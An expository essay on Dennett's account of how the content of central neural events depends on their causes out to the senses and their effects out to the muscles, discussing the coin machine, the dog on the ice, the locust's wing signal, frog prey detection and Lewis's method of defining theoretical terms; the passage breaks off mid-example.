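# Ascribing content to central brain states: why the meaning of a neural event depends on its causes and effects out to the senses and muscles

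## What it means to say that a brain event is about something

Neuroscientists and psychologists routinely describe brain events as being about things, as when they report cells that represent faces or activity that signals food. Philosophers call what such an event is about its content, and they call the property of being about something intentionality, a technical term that has little to do with intending to act. As Dennett and Haugeland (1987) point out in *Intentionality*, a belief can be about icebergs, but an iceberg is not about anything. A nerve impulse has a voltage, a duration and a place, but none of these shows an observer whether the impulse is about food, a face or nothing at all. In *The Mind and the Brain*, his 1965 Oxford doctoral thesis, the American philosopher Daniel Dennett made a proposal that has influenced the discussion ever since, that the content of a neural event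 depends on what normally causes it and on what it goes on to cause.

Franz Brentano, a nineteenth-century philosopher and psychologist, held that all mental phenomena have intentionality, meaning that they are about something, and that no physical phenomenon could have it. This would imply that the mind is not the brain. Few philosophers now accept that conclusion, but intentionality does differ from ordinary relations, which need two existing things. Nobody can sit next to Poseidon, yet people have believed in him, and a belief about Poseidon differs from a belief about Santa Claus although neither exists. Similarly, a brain event that is about food can occur when there is no food, and any account of what the event is about has to allow for this.

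### Neurons and their impulses

A neuron, or nerve cell, receives signals on branching fibres called dendrites and sends its own along a single fibre, the axon, which divides to reach many other cells. At most synapses, the junctions between cells, an arriving impulse releases a chemical that crosses a narrow gap. Some synapses excite the next cell, pushing it towards firing its own impulse, and others inhibit it. In Dennett's simplified rule, each excitatory arrival counts as +1 and each inhibitory arrival as −1, and a cell with a threshold of, for example, 3 fires whenever the sum at a given moment is 3 or more. Four excitatory arrivals and one inhibitory arrival make this cell fire, but a second inhibitory arrival stops it. Real synapses vary in strength, and their strength changes with use, which lets a network learn.

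Afferent neurons carry activity inward from the sense organs, and efferent neurons carry it outward to the muscles. The sense organs and the nerves that drive the muscles make up the periphery. Anatomists use "central nervous system" for the whole brain and spinal cord, including cells only one connection from a muscle. A narrower use of "central" is more helpful for questions about content. In this use, a central event is a neural event several connections away from both the sense organs and the muscles. Its causes are upstream of it, and its effects are downstream.

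An impulse in the optic nerve, which runs from the eye to the brain, is physically much like an impulse in a motor nerve, which runs to a muscle. Each is a brief change of voltage across the fibre's membrane that lasts about a thousandth of a second and travels along the fibre without fading. A stronger stimulus produces more frequent impulses, not larger ones. A physiologist could tell the fibres apart by their thickness, their speed and the chemical they release at the far end, but these differences don't make an impulse in one fibre about light or an impulse in the other about muscles.

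Signals from the different senses are just as alike. Dennett notes that signals from the eye and ear do not differ in any apparent respect from other afferent signals, and that there is nothing "C-sharpish" about the impulses that a C-sharp sets off. He mentions a partial exception for low notes, where fibres from the ear fire in step with the sound wave. This does not give the impulses a subject matter of their own, since a fibre from the skin can fire at the same rate when something vibrates against a finger. Pressure on a closed eye also shows this, since it makes cells in the retina fire and the person sees a patch of light where there is none.

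### Vehicle and content

The physical state or event that carries a content is called its vehicle. An English sentence and its French translation are different vehicles with the same content, and the word "bank" can carry two different contents. In the brain, the vehicle might be a burst of impulses in a single cell or a pattern across thousands of cells. A neuroscientist can measure the vehicle in great detail without knowing its content.

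The philosopher Frances Egan remarks in *How to Think about Mental Content* that mappings between neural states and things in the world are easy to come by. Three neural states can be paired one-to-one with three objects in six ways, and ten states with ten objects in 3,628,800 ways. Each pairing is a valid mapping, so something more than the existence of a mapping must determine what a neural state is about.

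In an example from Dennett and Haugeland, the vehicle stays fixed while the content changes. An American soft-drink machine contains a device that tests coins, and a genuine quarter puts the device into a certain physical state, Q. Some metal slugs also produce Q, and everyone counts those cases as mistakes. The Panamanian quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 produce Q too, because American mints struck them from the same stock as US quarters. If the machine is moved to Panama, where its job is to accept quarter-balboas, Q registers a quarter-balboa, and an American quarter that produces Q counts as a slug. The move changes nothing inside the machine, but it changes which occasions of Q count as misrepresentation, that is, as a state with a false content.

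A state's having a content is different from an observer's ascribing one to it. To ascribe content is to state in words what content a physical state has. A researcher who writes "food is here" beside a recording has ascribed a content, and may be wrong. Most philosophers who think that brain states represent things would add that the state had its content before anyone wrote the label. Dennett's thesis is more deflationary. When a receptor in the retina fires in response to light, a neurologist can treat the impulses as a signal about light, but the next neurons in line "do not read the signal at all". They respond to its physical properties. On this view, talk of content is a way of interpreting the cell's causes and effects, and content is not something the cell has in addition to them. Some ascriptions are still better than others, because an interpretation has to fit what the cell does.

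### The comparison with a computer

Dennett illustrates the position with a computer, which solves problems without "knowing" whether its signals refer to missile trajectories, taxpayers or votes. Suppose a computer's memory holds the pattern 101101, which is 45 when read as a binary number. That might be 45 votes or 45 degrees, and in another part of the program the same pattern might be an instruction. An engineer has to follow the connections to find out which, because inspecting the voltages won't settle it. If the pattern came from a counter on a ballot reader and determines the figure printed beside a candidate's name, it stands for votes.

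*Content and Consciousness*, the 1969 book that grew out of the thesis, makes the general claim that no electrical state in a computer has intrinsic significance, only the significance that builders and programmers give it by linking it with input and output. Dennett extends the claim even to the ink marks on the output paper. Muñoz-Suárez and De Brigard (2015) reprint the passage in *Content and Consciousness Revisited*, a collection of essays on the book.

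The comparison requires only that brains and computers both work by physical causes, not that they be built alike. If they do, what a signal is about affects the next component only through the signal's physical properties. But people write a computer's programs and read its printouts, and nobody does this for a brain. Dennett looked to natural selection and learning to fill that role. John Searle, an American philosopher and critic of computer models of the mind, argues in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* that a program by itself cannot constitute a mind, because programs are purely formal and minds have intrinsic content. The two philosophers can agree about the ballot computer but disagree about the brain. Searle's argument cannot settle that disagreement, because one of its premises is that minds have the intrinsic content that Dennett's account does without.

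### Stimulus, response and what lies between

Psychologists had to settle whether to interpret central events at all before they could ask how. In the 1950s many still worked under some form of behaviourism, the doctrine that psychology should study observable behaviour. Radical behaviourists such as B. F. Skinner sought laws connecting conditions in an animal's environment to what the animal does, and these laws excluded statements about what the animal believes or wants.

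This came from a problem of logic as well as a dislike of the unobservable. In the sentences of physics, one name for a thing can be replaced with another without changing whether the sentence is true. Dennett and Haugeland explain that sentences about content do not reliably allow this. Cicero and Tully were the same man, so if Cicero was an orator, Tully was an orator. But "Tom believes that Cicero denounced Catiline" does not imply that Tom believes that Tully did, since Tom may not know that the names belong to one man. The American logician W. V. O. Quine concluded that theories which rely on belief and meaning are incoherent, which would leave psychology with pure behaviourism or pure physiology.

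The opposing camp wanted to explain behaviour by interpreting the states between stimulus and response. Dennett later credited the philosopher Charles Taylor, whose *The Explanation of Behaviour* appeared in 1964, with suggesting this "centralist" alternative, which hardly anyone had then examined. The thesis makes two objections to strict behaviourism. First, events inside the skull are as physical as movements of the limbs. A behaviourist physics would reduce brittleness to statements about when things break and ignore crystal structure. Second, behaviourists broke their own rules. "The rat grabbed the lever" already interprets a movement by its purpose, whereas a strict description would mention only the paw's path through space. Dennett and Haugeland found the same inconsistency in theories that define the stimulus as the "perceived" stimulus or the response by its "intended" effect.

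The complaint about brittleness is sound, but it supports less than the centralists wanted. A physiologist can study what happens between stimulus and response in purely physical terms. Dennett concedes that a complete account of this kind would predict every movement an animal makes without mentioning content, but he holds that it would not explain why the movements suit the animal's circumstances. The complaint about the lever supports interpretation more strongly, though it shows only that psychologists had not managed without interpretation, not that they never could. In practice the centralists largely won. Psychologists went back to describing inner states by what they are about, and neuroscientists do so daily. But being willing to ascribe contents in general does not settle what makes a particular ascription correct.

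### A chain of three cells

The difficulty appears even in a network of three cells. A touch receptor in the skin excites a middle cell, which excites a motor neuron whose axon runs to a muscle. When something touches the skin, the three cells fire in turn and the muscle contracts.

The outer two cells are easy to label because each is one step from something outside the nervous system that an observer can name. The receptor's impulse means something like "touch here" and the motor neuron's something like "contract". These labels are modest, and Dennett doubts that it helps to assign any message to an impulse in a motor nerve, since the physical explanation is already clear, just as nobody says that pressing the starter button orders a car's engine to start.

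The middle cell's content is harder to determine. It might be "touch here", because the cell fires whenever something touches the skin, or "contract", because the muscle contracts whenever the cell fires. "Something harmful is touching the skin" and "pull away" fit just as well. One could also call the cell a mere relay and give it no content. Examining the cell more closely will not help, because its impulses are like those of its neighbours, and in such a simple chain there may be no further fact to find. Philosophers call content indeterminate when no fact decides between rival ascriptions of it.

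Real middle cells have many connections, so their impulses have more candidate meanings. A cell with five excitatory inputs, each either active or silent, and the threshold of 3 from Dennett's rule would fire for 16 of the 32 possible input patterns, and its impulse would be the same each time. Dennett calls such signals ambiguous and argues that the brain benefits from the ambiguity. Neurons die and misfire, and by a calculation that Dennett takes from the computer scientist Michael Arbib, a single file of 70 cells, each with a 1 per cent chance of failure, would deliver the right output only about half the time. Sending each message through many cells at once guards against this, and if every cell takes part in many messages, the brain needs far fewer cells. However, an observer then cannot identify a message from one cell in the middle. Impulses in the last rank of motor neurons are unambiguous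 by comparison, because they make a given muscle contract, but the same contraction of an arm muscle may be part of a greeting or a punch.

### Three questions about content

Disputes about the middle cell easily run together three questions.

The content of a central event is fixed by whatever facts, if any, make it true that the event is about food and not something else. Its causes and effects are one candidate, but a philosopher might instead appeal to its evolutionary history or to a resemblance between patterns in the brain and patterns in the world. If all such facts together fit two ascriptions equally well, the content is indeterminate, and no future instrument will change that.

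A brain state can have a definite content even if nobody has discovered it, just as Egyptian hieroglyphs had definite contents through all the centuries when nobody could read them. In 1965 Dennett thought that the brain's complexity would keep our thoughts private for decades, which he meant as a remark about the practical state of neurology. Researchers now have tools that neurologists lacked then. A decoder is a statistical procedure that predicts a stimulus, action or thought from recorded activity. In an intervention, an experimenter directly stimulates, silences or replaces a state and observes what follows. Both provide evidence about content, but how good that evidence is depends partly on what fixes content. If effects matter as well as causes, a decoder that predicts the stimulus perfectly still gives researchers only part of what there is to know about the content.

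A brain state might have a definite content that no English sentence fits exactly, even if a researcher knew all the relevant facts about the state. The coin machine illustrates the difficulty. Its makers describe state Q as registering a US quarter, but the mechanism tests only physical properties such as weight and diameter. It does not respond to the government or currency that "US quarter" implies. "Disc of such a weight and size" is closer to what the mechanism distinguishes, but it omits the purpose for which the machine was installed.

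## The two conditions: what normally causes an event and what it leads to

State Q in the coin machine has a typical cause, a disc of a certain weight and size, and its use is to let a customer buy a drink. Dennett's thesis describes neural events in the same two ways. An early chapter gives a simple, provisional rule that a signal has the content that p if it normally fires when p is true and only then. "Signal" here means all the firing that a stimulus produces at one level of the network, not a single cell's impulse. Under this rule, a signal that normally fires when, and only when, there is food in front of the animal has the content "food is here".

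Chapter 6 of the thesis replaces the stopgap with two conditions. Under the source condition, an event's content depends on the kind of stimulation that normally produces it. Under the effect condition, content also depends on which further signals the event triggers, assists or blocks and, through them, on the behaviour it directs. *Content and Consciousness* keeps both conditions and requires the effects to be appropriate. The account depends heavily on the terms "normally" and "appropriate", which Dennett explains by natural selection.

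### Appropriate effects

Dennett imagines three strains of a primitive organism that respond differently to a certain kind of contact. Strain A contracts or backs away, strain B wriggles slightly, and strain C moves towards the point of contact and engulfs whatever is there. If harmful things usually cause the contact, strain A survives, strain B tends to die off and strain C soon disappears. If food usually causes it, strain C does best and strain A worst. None of the organisms recognises anything as harmful or nourishing. Backing away is appropriate in the harmful environment only because it helps the strain to survive there.

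Dennett concedes that defining "appropriate" in terms of survival is close to a tautology, since whatever is appropriate tends to aid survival. But the definition is useful because an observer can judge whether a signal's effects are appropriate before ascribing any content to it. If "appropriate" meant "suited to what the signal is about", it would be circular to use those effects to work out what the signal is about.

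Neural signals begin to differ in content once organisms respond differently to different stimuli. A strain that retreats from both harmful and nourishing contacts escapes injury but starves, while a strain that retreats only from harmful ones survives. Once its descendants have inherited the right connections, Dennett is willing to speak of danger signals and of signals of something beneficial. In the thesis, he treats pain the same way. Calling a signal painful does not explain why the animal withdraws, because in his theoretical use of the term, pain signals are just the ones that make an organism withdraw.

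Natural selection is too slow to account for what one animal learns, so Dennett describes a similar process inside the brain. If a neutral signal regularly comes just before a pain signal, it can come to trigger withdrawal by itself, as a "harbinger" of harm. Pain signals also block motor activity that would interfere with withdrawing. They don't block motor activity that helps, and this activity becomes more likely to recur because firing makes a cell easier to fire again. So a dog can acquire an appropriate response that none of its ancestors had. But a signal's regular effect may not be an appropriate one, because useless but harmless effects can also become established. Dennett suggests that a happy dog's tail-wagging may be an example.

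Selection can, however, favour a response that is wrong more often than it is right. Suppose that a predator casts one in ten of the shadows that pass over an animal and drifting leaves cast the rest. The animal loses one unit of energy each time it flees. If it stays put, it loses nothing under a leaf but an average of 50 units under a predator. Over ten shadows, an animal that always flees loses 10 units and an animal that never flees loses 50. Selection will therefore favour fleeing, although nine alarms in ten are false.

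The "normal" source of the alarm signal is better understood as the source that explains why the connection survived, which here is the predator. If the normal source were the most frequent one, the signal would mean "leaf". *Content and Consciousness* suggests the first reading, because it ties each ascription of content to a hypothesis about how evolution produced an arrangement that works so well.

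### The dog on the ice, the idle food signal and the burned dog

The main example in Dennett's thesis is a dog that refuses to cross thin ice to reach a steak. A future scientist can record all the activity in the dog's brain. The sight of the steak sets off visual signals like those from the dog's earlier encounters with steak. These signals make the dog salivate and start the motor activity that usually comes before an approach or an attack. Other signals then block this motor activity, and the scientist traces them to structures that developed when the dog fell through thin ice earlier in its life.

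Dennett gives the visual signals the content "there's a steak", the motor activity "get the steak" and the blocking signals "stop; it's not worth the discomfort". The structures that formed after the fall store the information that ice of this appearance is too thin to walk on. (Whether "steak" or "meat" is the right word is a separate difficulty.)

The recordings count against some rival explanations. For example, a dog that had not noticed the steak would not salivate at it or begin to approach. Dennett also prefers his account to the suggestion that the dog is averse to smooth horizontal surfaces, but the evidence described does not rule this out, because a fall through ice might also leave a dog afraid of polished floors. The scientist would have to test the dog on a polished floor to find out. Dennett admits that the data do not strictly determine the contents and that the wording is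 fanciful.

This example illustrates how a scientist would use both conditions, but it can't prove that both are necessary, because the dog's signals satisfy both. The signals that Dennett labels "there's a steak" are normally caused by steaks, and they make the dog move towards them. Testing whether either condition is necessary requires a case in which that condition fails and the other holds.

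*Content and Consciousness* illustrates the effect condition with a signal that fires only when food is present but never starts the animal eating. On Dennett's view, even this reliable link to food does not give the signal the content "food is here". The book distinguishes information that is *for* a system from information that is of use only to the system's builders or observers. Information is for an animal only if the animal has a use for it that serves its needs.

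This case supports the effect condition only if the signal has no effects suited to food at all. If the signal makes the animal salivate, remember the place or call its young, it could be about food even if it never makes the animal eat. Even if the signal has no such effects, a philosopher who thinks that causes are enough can answer that the animal has a good food detector and fails to use it, much as a working smoke sensor may have a disconnected alarm.

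Dennett extends the argument to memory with the example of a dog that burns itself in a fire. The resulting sensory activity changes the dog's brain so that some later signals have different effects. He argues that if these changes do not lead the dog to avoid fires, there is no reason to describe them as storing the information that fire hurts. This example is more persuasive than the food signal, because a trace of the past is clearly not enough for memory. The fire may also leave a scar on the dog's paw, and nobody thinks that the scar stores the information that fire hurts. But avoiding fires is too narrow a test, because a dog that remembered the burn might still lie near a fire on a cold night or run past one to reach its puppies, and only a moment's hesitation would reveal the memory.

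In all of these cases the source is as it should be, so none of them tests the source condition. Dennett defends that condition with a general argument. Unless we know what stimulation a signal is sensitive to, we can't explain in evolutionary terms why its effects are appropriate, and so we can't say what the signal is about.

Suppose the smell of food sets off one signal, an empty stomach sets off another, and either can start an animal eating. The signal from the nose might mean "food is here", but the signal from the stomach could not, since it fires just as readily when there is no food nearby. If the two signals have the same effects all the way to the muscles, only their causes can explain the difference in content.

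### The locust's wing signal

In *Brain Writing and Mind Reading*, Dennett (1975) asks whether a scientist could ever read a person's beliefs in the brain as though they were written there. He warns that a code may carry information for the scientist without carrying it for the person, or even for the person's brain. His example comes from a 1969 discussion of neural coding by D. H. Perkel and T. H. Bullock. Certain nerve signals in a flying locust accurately encode the position of its wings, but the insect "apparently makes no use of this information". When experimenters replaced the signals with random ones, the locust flew no worse.

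If this is right, the locust's wing signal is a real example of meeting the source condition but failing the effect condition. A decoder would recover the position of the wings accurately, but a researcher who concluded from this that the locust was keeping track of its wings would be mistaken.

The claim seems to rest on experiments like those in Wilson and Gettrup's *A Stretch Reflex Controlling Wingbeat Frequency in Grasshoppers* (1963), but the physiology is more complicated. A locust has a stretch receptor at the hinge of each of its four wings, and each receptor fires once or twice when the wing is near the top of its stroke. When Wilson and Gettrup destroyed any two receptors, the wings beat about 10 per cent more slowly. Destroying three reduced the rate to about three-quarters of normal, and destroying all four reduced it to about half. So the locust does use these signals to keep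 its wings beating fast enough.

The exact timing of the impulses seemed not to matter. A locust's front and back wings normally beat about 8 milliseconds out of step. Wilson and Gettrup waxed them together so they moved as one, which by their estimate shifted the relative timing of the receptors' impulses by at least 5 milliseconds. The flight muscles kept their usual staggered pattern of activity, although the wings could no longer follow it, and the frequency stayed normal. The impulses thus carried information about the timing of the wingbeat, which the locust apparently ignored, but they also had a general stimulating effect that its flight depended on. Random impulses would keep up the stimulation without preserving the timing, which would explain the result Dennett reports.

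But timing also mattered. Wendler (1974), in *The influence of proprioceptive feedback on Locust flight co-ordination*, moved one front wing of a tethered locust up and down and recorded the activity of muscles in all the wings. The locust's own flight rhythm could synchronize with the imposed movement if the two frequencies differed by no more than 10 to 15 per cent. Moving a wing stimulates other sense organs besides the stretch receptor, so this experiment did not show which of them was responsible.

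Malcolm Burrows then reported direct connections from the stretch receptors to the flight motor neurons, in a 1975 paper that Niven describes as highly influential. Pearson and Wolf later found that removing another sense organ, at the base of the hindwing, delayed the activity of the muscles that raise the wings.

Dennett's principle still holds despite these findings. If a signal had no effect on the locust, its accuracy would matter only to the scientist. But the wing signal is no longer a good example. The claim that an animal makes no use of a signal covers all of the signal's effects in all normal conditions, and experimenters can test only some of them.

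### What the frog's signal is about

In the frog, causes and effects suggest different contents. For *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Jerome Lettvin, Humberto Maturana, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts recorded from fibres in the frog's optic nerve while they moved objects in front of the animal. One type of fibre responded best when a small dark object entered its part of the visual field and moved about there intermittently. These fibres did not respond when the lights dimmed or when a colour photograph of a frog's habitat moved across the field, but they responded well when a fly-sized object moved against the photograph. A frog will leap at almost any object of the right size that moves like an insect, and it will starve among dead flies because they do not move.

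When these fibres fire and the frog snaps, the content of the signal might be "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing". A lead pellet that rolls past will produce the same signal and the same snap. Whether the frog has misrepresented the pellet depends on which content is correct.

Fred Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) says that a signal carries the information that something is a fly only if the probability that it is a fly, given the signal and what the receiver already knows, is 1. Suppose the signal is a neuron firing, and that flies cause 95 of every 100 firings and pellets cause the other five. The probability of a fly is then 0.95, so the signal does not carry the information that there is a fly. If everything that sets it off is small, dark and moving, it does carry the information that something small, dark and moving is there. The definition is exact, but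 it makes false information impossible, because as soon as something new can set off the signal, the information it carries becomes general enough to cover the new cause.

Dretske tried to explain how an inner state can be false by appealing to learning. Suppose a child learns to recognise robins in a place where nothing else looks like one. During the lessons, the child's inner state carries the information that a robin is present. This fixes the state's content, so the state is false if a lookalike later produces it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that a lookalike would also have produced the state during the lessons, if one had come along. Dretske's account also may not apply to the frog, whose responses to prey are largely inborn.

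Dretske later brought in effects. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), a state represents what it indicates only if it has come to control some movement because it indicates that thing. In an example from Dretske's later work, a bird eats a poisonous monarch butterfly, vomits, and afterwards avoids a harmless species that looks like the monarch. The bird's inner state now controls avoidance because it used to indicate poisonous butterflies, so it misrepresents the harmless butterfly as poisonous. This account is much closer to Dennett's burned dog example than to Dretske's 1981 theory.

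Ruth Millikan's *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) explains content mainly by how a representation is used. Millikan calls whatever uses a representation its consumer. The representation's content is the condition that must hold for the consumer to do its job in the way that explains why selection preserved it. In the frog, the consumer is the machinery for snapping and swallowing, which helped the frog's ancestors when there was food where the tongue landed, whatever the food's colour. The content is therefore something like "frog food there", and the signal is false when a pellet triggers it, even if the frog's eye is working perfectly.

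This theory allows for false alarms. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. The slap can mean "danger" even if most slaps are mistakes, because diving helps only when there is danger.

However, a theory that gives causes so little weight can assign strange contents. Paul Pietroski, a philosopher of language and mind, imagines creatures called kimus that acquire an inner mechanism for responding to red, and a liking for red things. Every morning they climb a hill to see the red sunrise, and so happen to avoid the snorfs, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Climbing the hill helps the kimus because there are no snorfs there, so Millikan's theory seems to imply that the mechanism's signal means "no snorfs there". But a kimu wouldn't recognise a snorf if it met one. One can accept this result, or take it as a reason to restore a source condition, under which the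 signal is about something red.

In *A Mark of the Mental* (2017), Karen Neander holds that a signal's content is what the detector has the function of responding to. Selection shaped the frog's visual system to produce this signal in response to things that are small, dark and moving, so the signal represents those features. It does not represent nourishment, because the eye does not respond to nourishment. Neander argues that this fits the way neuroscientists explain how frogs and toads catch prey. On this theory, the frog represents the pellet correctly and is mistaken only in swallowing it. The frog misrepresents something only when its visual system is at fault, as when damage makes the signal fire at a slug that is lying still.

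| What sets off the signal | "Food" (Millikan) | "Small dark moving thing" (Neander) |
|---|---|---|
| A fly passing a healthy frog | True | True |
| A lead pellet passing a healthy frog | False | True |
| An edible slug lying still near a frog with a damaged detector | True, by luck | False |

Much of this disagreement comes from asking different causal questions. Size, darkness and movement explain why the signal fires. Nourishment explains why snapping was worth the effort, and so why the connection between signal and snap survived. "Fly" does worst of the three, because a fly's appearance explains the signal and its food value explains the benefit. Another kind of insect with the same appearance and food value would have triggered the same signal and provided the same benefit.

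In *Eliminate the Middletoad!*, Dennett (1987) discusses a similar case from the neuroscientist Jörg-Peter Ewert's work on toads. Ewert interpreted the firing of one type of cell as "stimulus recognized as prey". When these cells fire together with cells that respond to movement anywhere in the visual field, the toad turns towards the object. Toads will go on striking at dummies indefinitely, so the firing does not guarantee that prey is present. Dennett argues that correlations of the kind Dretske relied on set at most the outer limits of what the firing could mean. Within those limits, Ewert could settle on "prey" because what normally follows the firing is appropriate for a toad with prey in front of it.

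Dennett uses both conditions to choose a label, but he regards the label as approximate and partly a matter of convenience. On his view, a dummy causes a misrepresentation if "prey" is the best label, but there may be no fact that makes "prey" exactly right and "small moving thing" wrong. Millikan and Neander both want content to be more determinate than this.

Dennett's *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) argues for leaving some questions open. It imagines moving the last frogs of a fly-catching species to a zoo, where keepers launch food pellets past them. The detectors now serve to help the frogs catch pellets, as the coin machine in Panama serves to accept quarter-balboas. Over generations, selection may come to maintain the detectors because they help the frogs catch pellets, but this need not settle when the signal stopped being about flies.

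Effects are more decisive in ruling out a fourth candidate for the signal's content, "pattern of light on the retina". A certain pattern of light causes the signal at least as reliably as a fly does, so Neander has to add a principle that favours more distant causes to exclude it. Dennett excludes it with the effect condition, because the signal sends the frog's tongue to a place in front of its head, which is an appropriate way to treat an object there but not an image inside the eye. Dennett's thesis already justifies ascribing content about objects by how an animal's brain uses its signals.

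### Thoughts that never reach the muscles

People often think without moving, which seems to be a problem for the effect condition. In 1947 Scott Smith, an American anaesthetist, had colleagues paralyse him completely with curare and ventilate him artificially. He stayed conscious throughout and later recalled what the others had said and done. His thoughts had definite contents even though they could not cause any movement.

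The effect condition in Dennett's thesis is about capacities, so an event can have content without producing a movement, and Smith's experience does not refute the condition. On this thesis, stored information is nothing more than a capacity for controlling appropriate behaviour. Philosophers call such a capacity a disposition, meaning a readiness to behave in a certain way if certain conditions arise. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Similarly, Smith's thoughts would have led to speech or movement if the drug had not blocked the junctions between nerves and muscles, and his memories of the experiment did lead to speech once the drug wore off. The idle food signal is different because it fails to start a meal even when nothing blocks its normal effects.

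Dennett suggests that ordinary silent thinking involves a milder kind of blocking. He describes speech as the result of a hierarchy of signals. A high-level signal might have the content "apologise!", lower ones select a sequence of speech sounds, and the lowest drive the tongue, lips and lungs. If the brain blocks only the lowest level, the person talks silently in definite words, at about the speed of speech. If it blocks the process earlier, before the sounds are selected, the person may have the faster kind of thought that is not yet in particular words. Dennett offers this as a hypothesis and declines to say that the thoughts are identical with the signals. On this hypothesis, a signal can have content without producing movement because signals of the same type produce speech on other occasions.

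A belief may also go unexpressed for a lifetime. Dennett's 1975 essay describes Sam, an art critic who praises, buys and promotes his son's mediocre paintings. Sam may be blinded by love and think the paintings are good, or he may know they are poor and want to help his son. If he knows, he will never admit it, so everything he ever does fits both explanations. Dennett grants that, intuitively, Sam really has one belief or the other. Dispositions can account for the difference. Someone could show Sam one of the paintings and convince him that a stranger had painted it. He would then praise it if he thought it good, and probably not otherwise. Sam has one disposition or the other even if nobody ever tests him.

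The appeal to dispositions needs a limit, because almost any brain event would cause almost any behaviour after enough rewiring. A surgeon could make even the idle food signal start a meal by connecting it to the right neurons. Removing curare, unlike adding a new connection, restores the nervous system to the condition in which evolution and learning shaped it. So the effect condition depends on an idea of what is normal as much as the source condition does.

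The effect condition is hardest to apply to someone who has been completely paralysed since birth. Such a person's thoughts would affect memory, attention and other thoughts, but they would never have had a working connection to the muscles, so removing a blockage could not restore one. A defender of the condition could appeal to what the same kinds of thoughts do in other people, or could accept effects within the brain as sufficient.

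## Why the chain runs all the way to the senses and the muscles

A defender who thinks effects within the brain are enough still has to say what those effects are, and they are further neural events. Suppose a thought in the paralysed person's brain strengthens one set of connections and quiets another. This helps an observer interpret the thought only if the observer already knows what those connections do. Otherwise, the observer has several events to interpret instead of one.

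In the thesis, Dennett argues that any signal's functions are to trigger, help or block other signals. Describing one signal's functions therefore requires referring to the functions of many others, and the same is true of each of those.

### Following a signal in both directions

An observer who knows that a central signal P triggers another signal, Q, knows very little about what P does until they know what Q does. If Q triggers U and helps to trigger V, the observer must then find out what U and V do. Since the network has a finite number of cells, a path downstream must eventually reach a muscle or gland, stop at a cell that affects nothing further, or return to a cell already on the path. A cell that affects nothing is of no use to the animal, and a loop only leads back to signals whose functions are still unknown. But where the path reaches a muscle or gland, the observer can describe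 an effect without mentioning another signal, for example that the jaw opens or saliva flows.

Upstream, a path may lead back to a sense organ, to a cell that fires spontaneously, or round a loop. The observer can name a cause outside the network, such as sugar on the tongue, only at a sense organ. So the description of P is complete only when it reaches the senses on one side and the muscles on the other. A dictionary written entirely in an unknown language presents the same problem, because every definition leads to more words of that language. The reader needs pictures, or a speaker who points at things, to learn what the words mean.

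Physiologists often stop tracing the chain before it reaches the senses or muscles. If they already know that Q makes an animal chew, and they find that P causes Q, they can say that P starts chewing without tracing Q to the jaw. But somebody first had to connect Q with the jaw, so their description of P still depends on that link to the muscles.

Tracing a signal in one direction is often not enough to show what it means. Dennett borrows a model of hammering from the psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram, in which a high-level unit keeps the hammer going until visual feedback shows that the head of the nail is flush with the wood. The unit's outgoing signals make an arm move up and down, but the same movement could be used to crush garlic. The signal from the eye that switches the unit off identifies the job as hammering.

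A signal's function also depends on what the brain has already stored. In the dog on the ice, signals from a stored memory blocked the approach that the sight of a steak normally starts. Even a single cell shows this kind of dependence. Suppose a cell has five excitatory inputs and a threshold of 3, and an impulse arrives at one input. The cell fires if at least two of the other four inputs are active too, which is true of 11 of their 16 possible patterns. In 5 of those 11, the cell would have fired without the impulse. The impulse therefore makes a difference in only 6 of the 16 patterns, and describing its function means saying what it would do in each pattern.

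Dennett admits that it is somewhat circular to say that function depends on stored information, since storing information is itself a function. The circle is harmless because a physiologist can describe the storage physically, as changed connections, and include those connections in the network to be traced. But a tracing is accurate only for the network as it was at the time, because the same signal may have a different function once the animal learns something.

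### Lewis's way of defining everything at once

If each inner state gets its function from the others, it seems impossible to define any one of them before the rest. In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, the philosopher David Lewis (1972) gives a way to define them all together. He introduces it with a detective who tells the people gathered in a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. In the detective's story, X was once Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, Y set a time bomb in the attic, X handed Z a lead pipe in the billiard room, and so on. The listeners have never heard the names X, Y and Z used this way, but they all understand "attic" and "billiard room". If they learn that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, they have learned who X, Y and Z are.

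To state this formally, write the theory that introduces the new names t₁, …, tₙ as one long sentence, T[t₁, …, tₙ]. Then replace each new name with a variable to get T[x₁, …, xₙ], and let every other word keep its ordinary meaning. Any list of n things that makes this formula true is a *realization* of the theory. The definition is then:

(t₁, …, tₙ) = the one list (x₁, …, xₙ) such that T[x₁, …, xₙ]

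The first name refers to the first thing in the list, the second name to the second, and so on. This isn't circular, because the right-hand side contains only variables and words people understood before the theory.

Lewis treats everyday psychology as a theory of this kind. Its clauses are platitudes about how sensory stimuli, mental states and bodily responses cause one another. "Pain" and other names for mental states are the new terms, and the words for stimuli and responses are among the old ones. Physiologists can then discover which neural states fill these causal roles, and the states may differ between species or people.

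Lewis used this method to define mental states rather than the contents of nerve signals, but it suits a network well. The variables stand for inner states, the clauses of T describe how these states trigger, help and block one another, and the words for stimuli and movements keep their usual meanings. Each inner state is then defined by its place in the whole pattern.

The definition works only if T has exactly one realization. Lewis's *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970) argues that if nothing realizes the theory, its terms name nothing, like "phlogiston", the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off. Lewis says the terms also name nothing if several lists realize the theory, because there would be no good reason to choose one list over another. The philosopher John Winnie had offered a proof that no scientific theory can have a unique realization. Lewis accepts the proof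 but replies that nearly all of Winnie's extra realizations depend on changing the meaning of some of the old words. For a nervous system, the old words that matter most are the labels at the periphery.

### Two channels that look the same from inside

Imagine an insect with two taste sensors, S1 and S2, and two motor cells, M1 and M2. S1 excites a central cell A, which excites M1. S2 excites a central cell B, which excites M2. A and B inhibit each other, so the insect doesn't try to make both movements at once. Suppose that S1 responds to sugar and S2 to bitter substances, and that M1 extends the mouthparts and M2 withdraws them. Then T[x₁, x₂] is:

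Sugar triggers x₁, and bitter substances trigger x₂. x₁ makes the mouthparts extend, and x₂ makes them withdraw. x₁ and x₂ inhibit each other.

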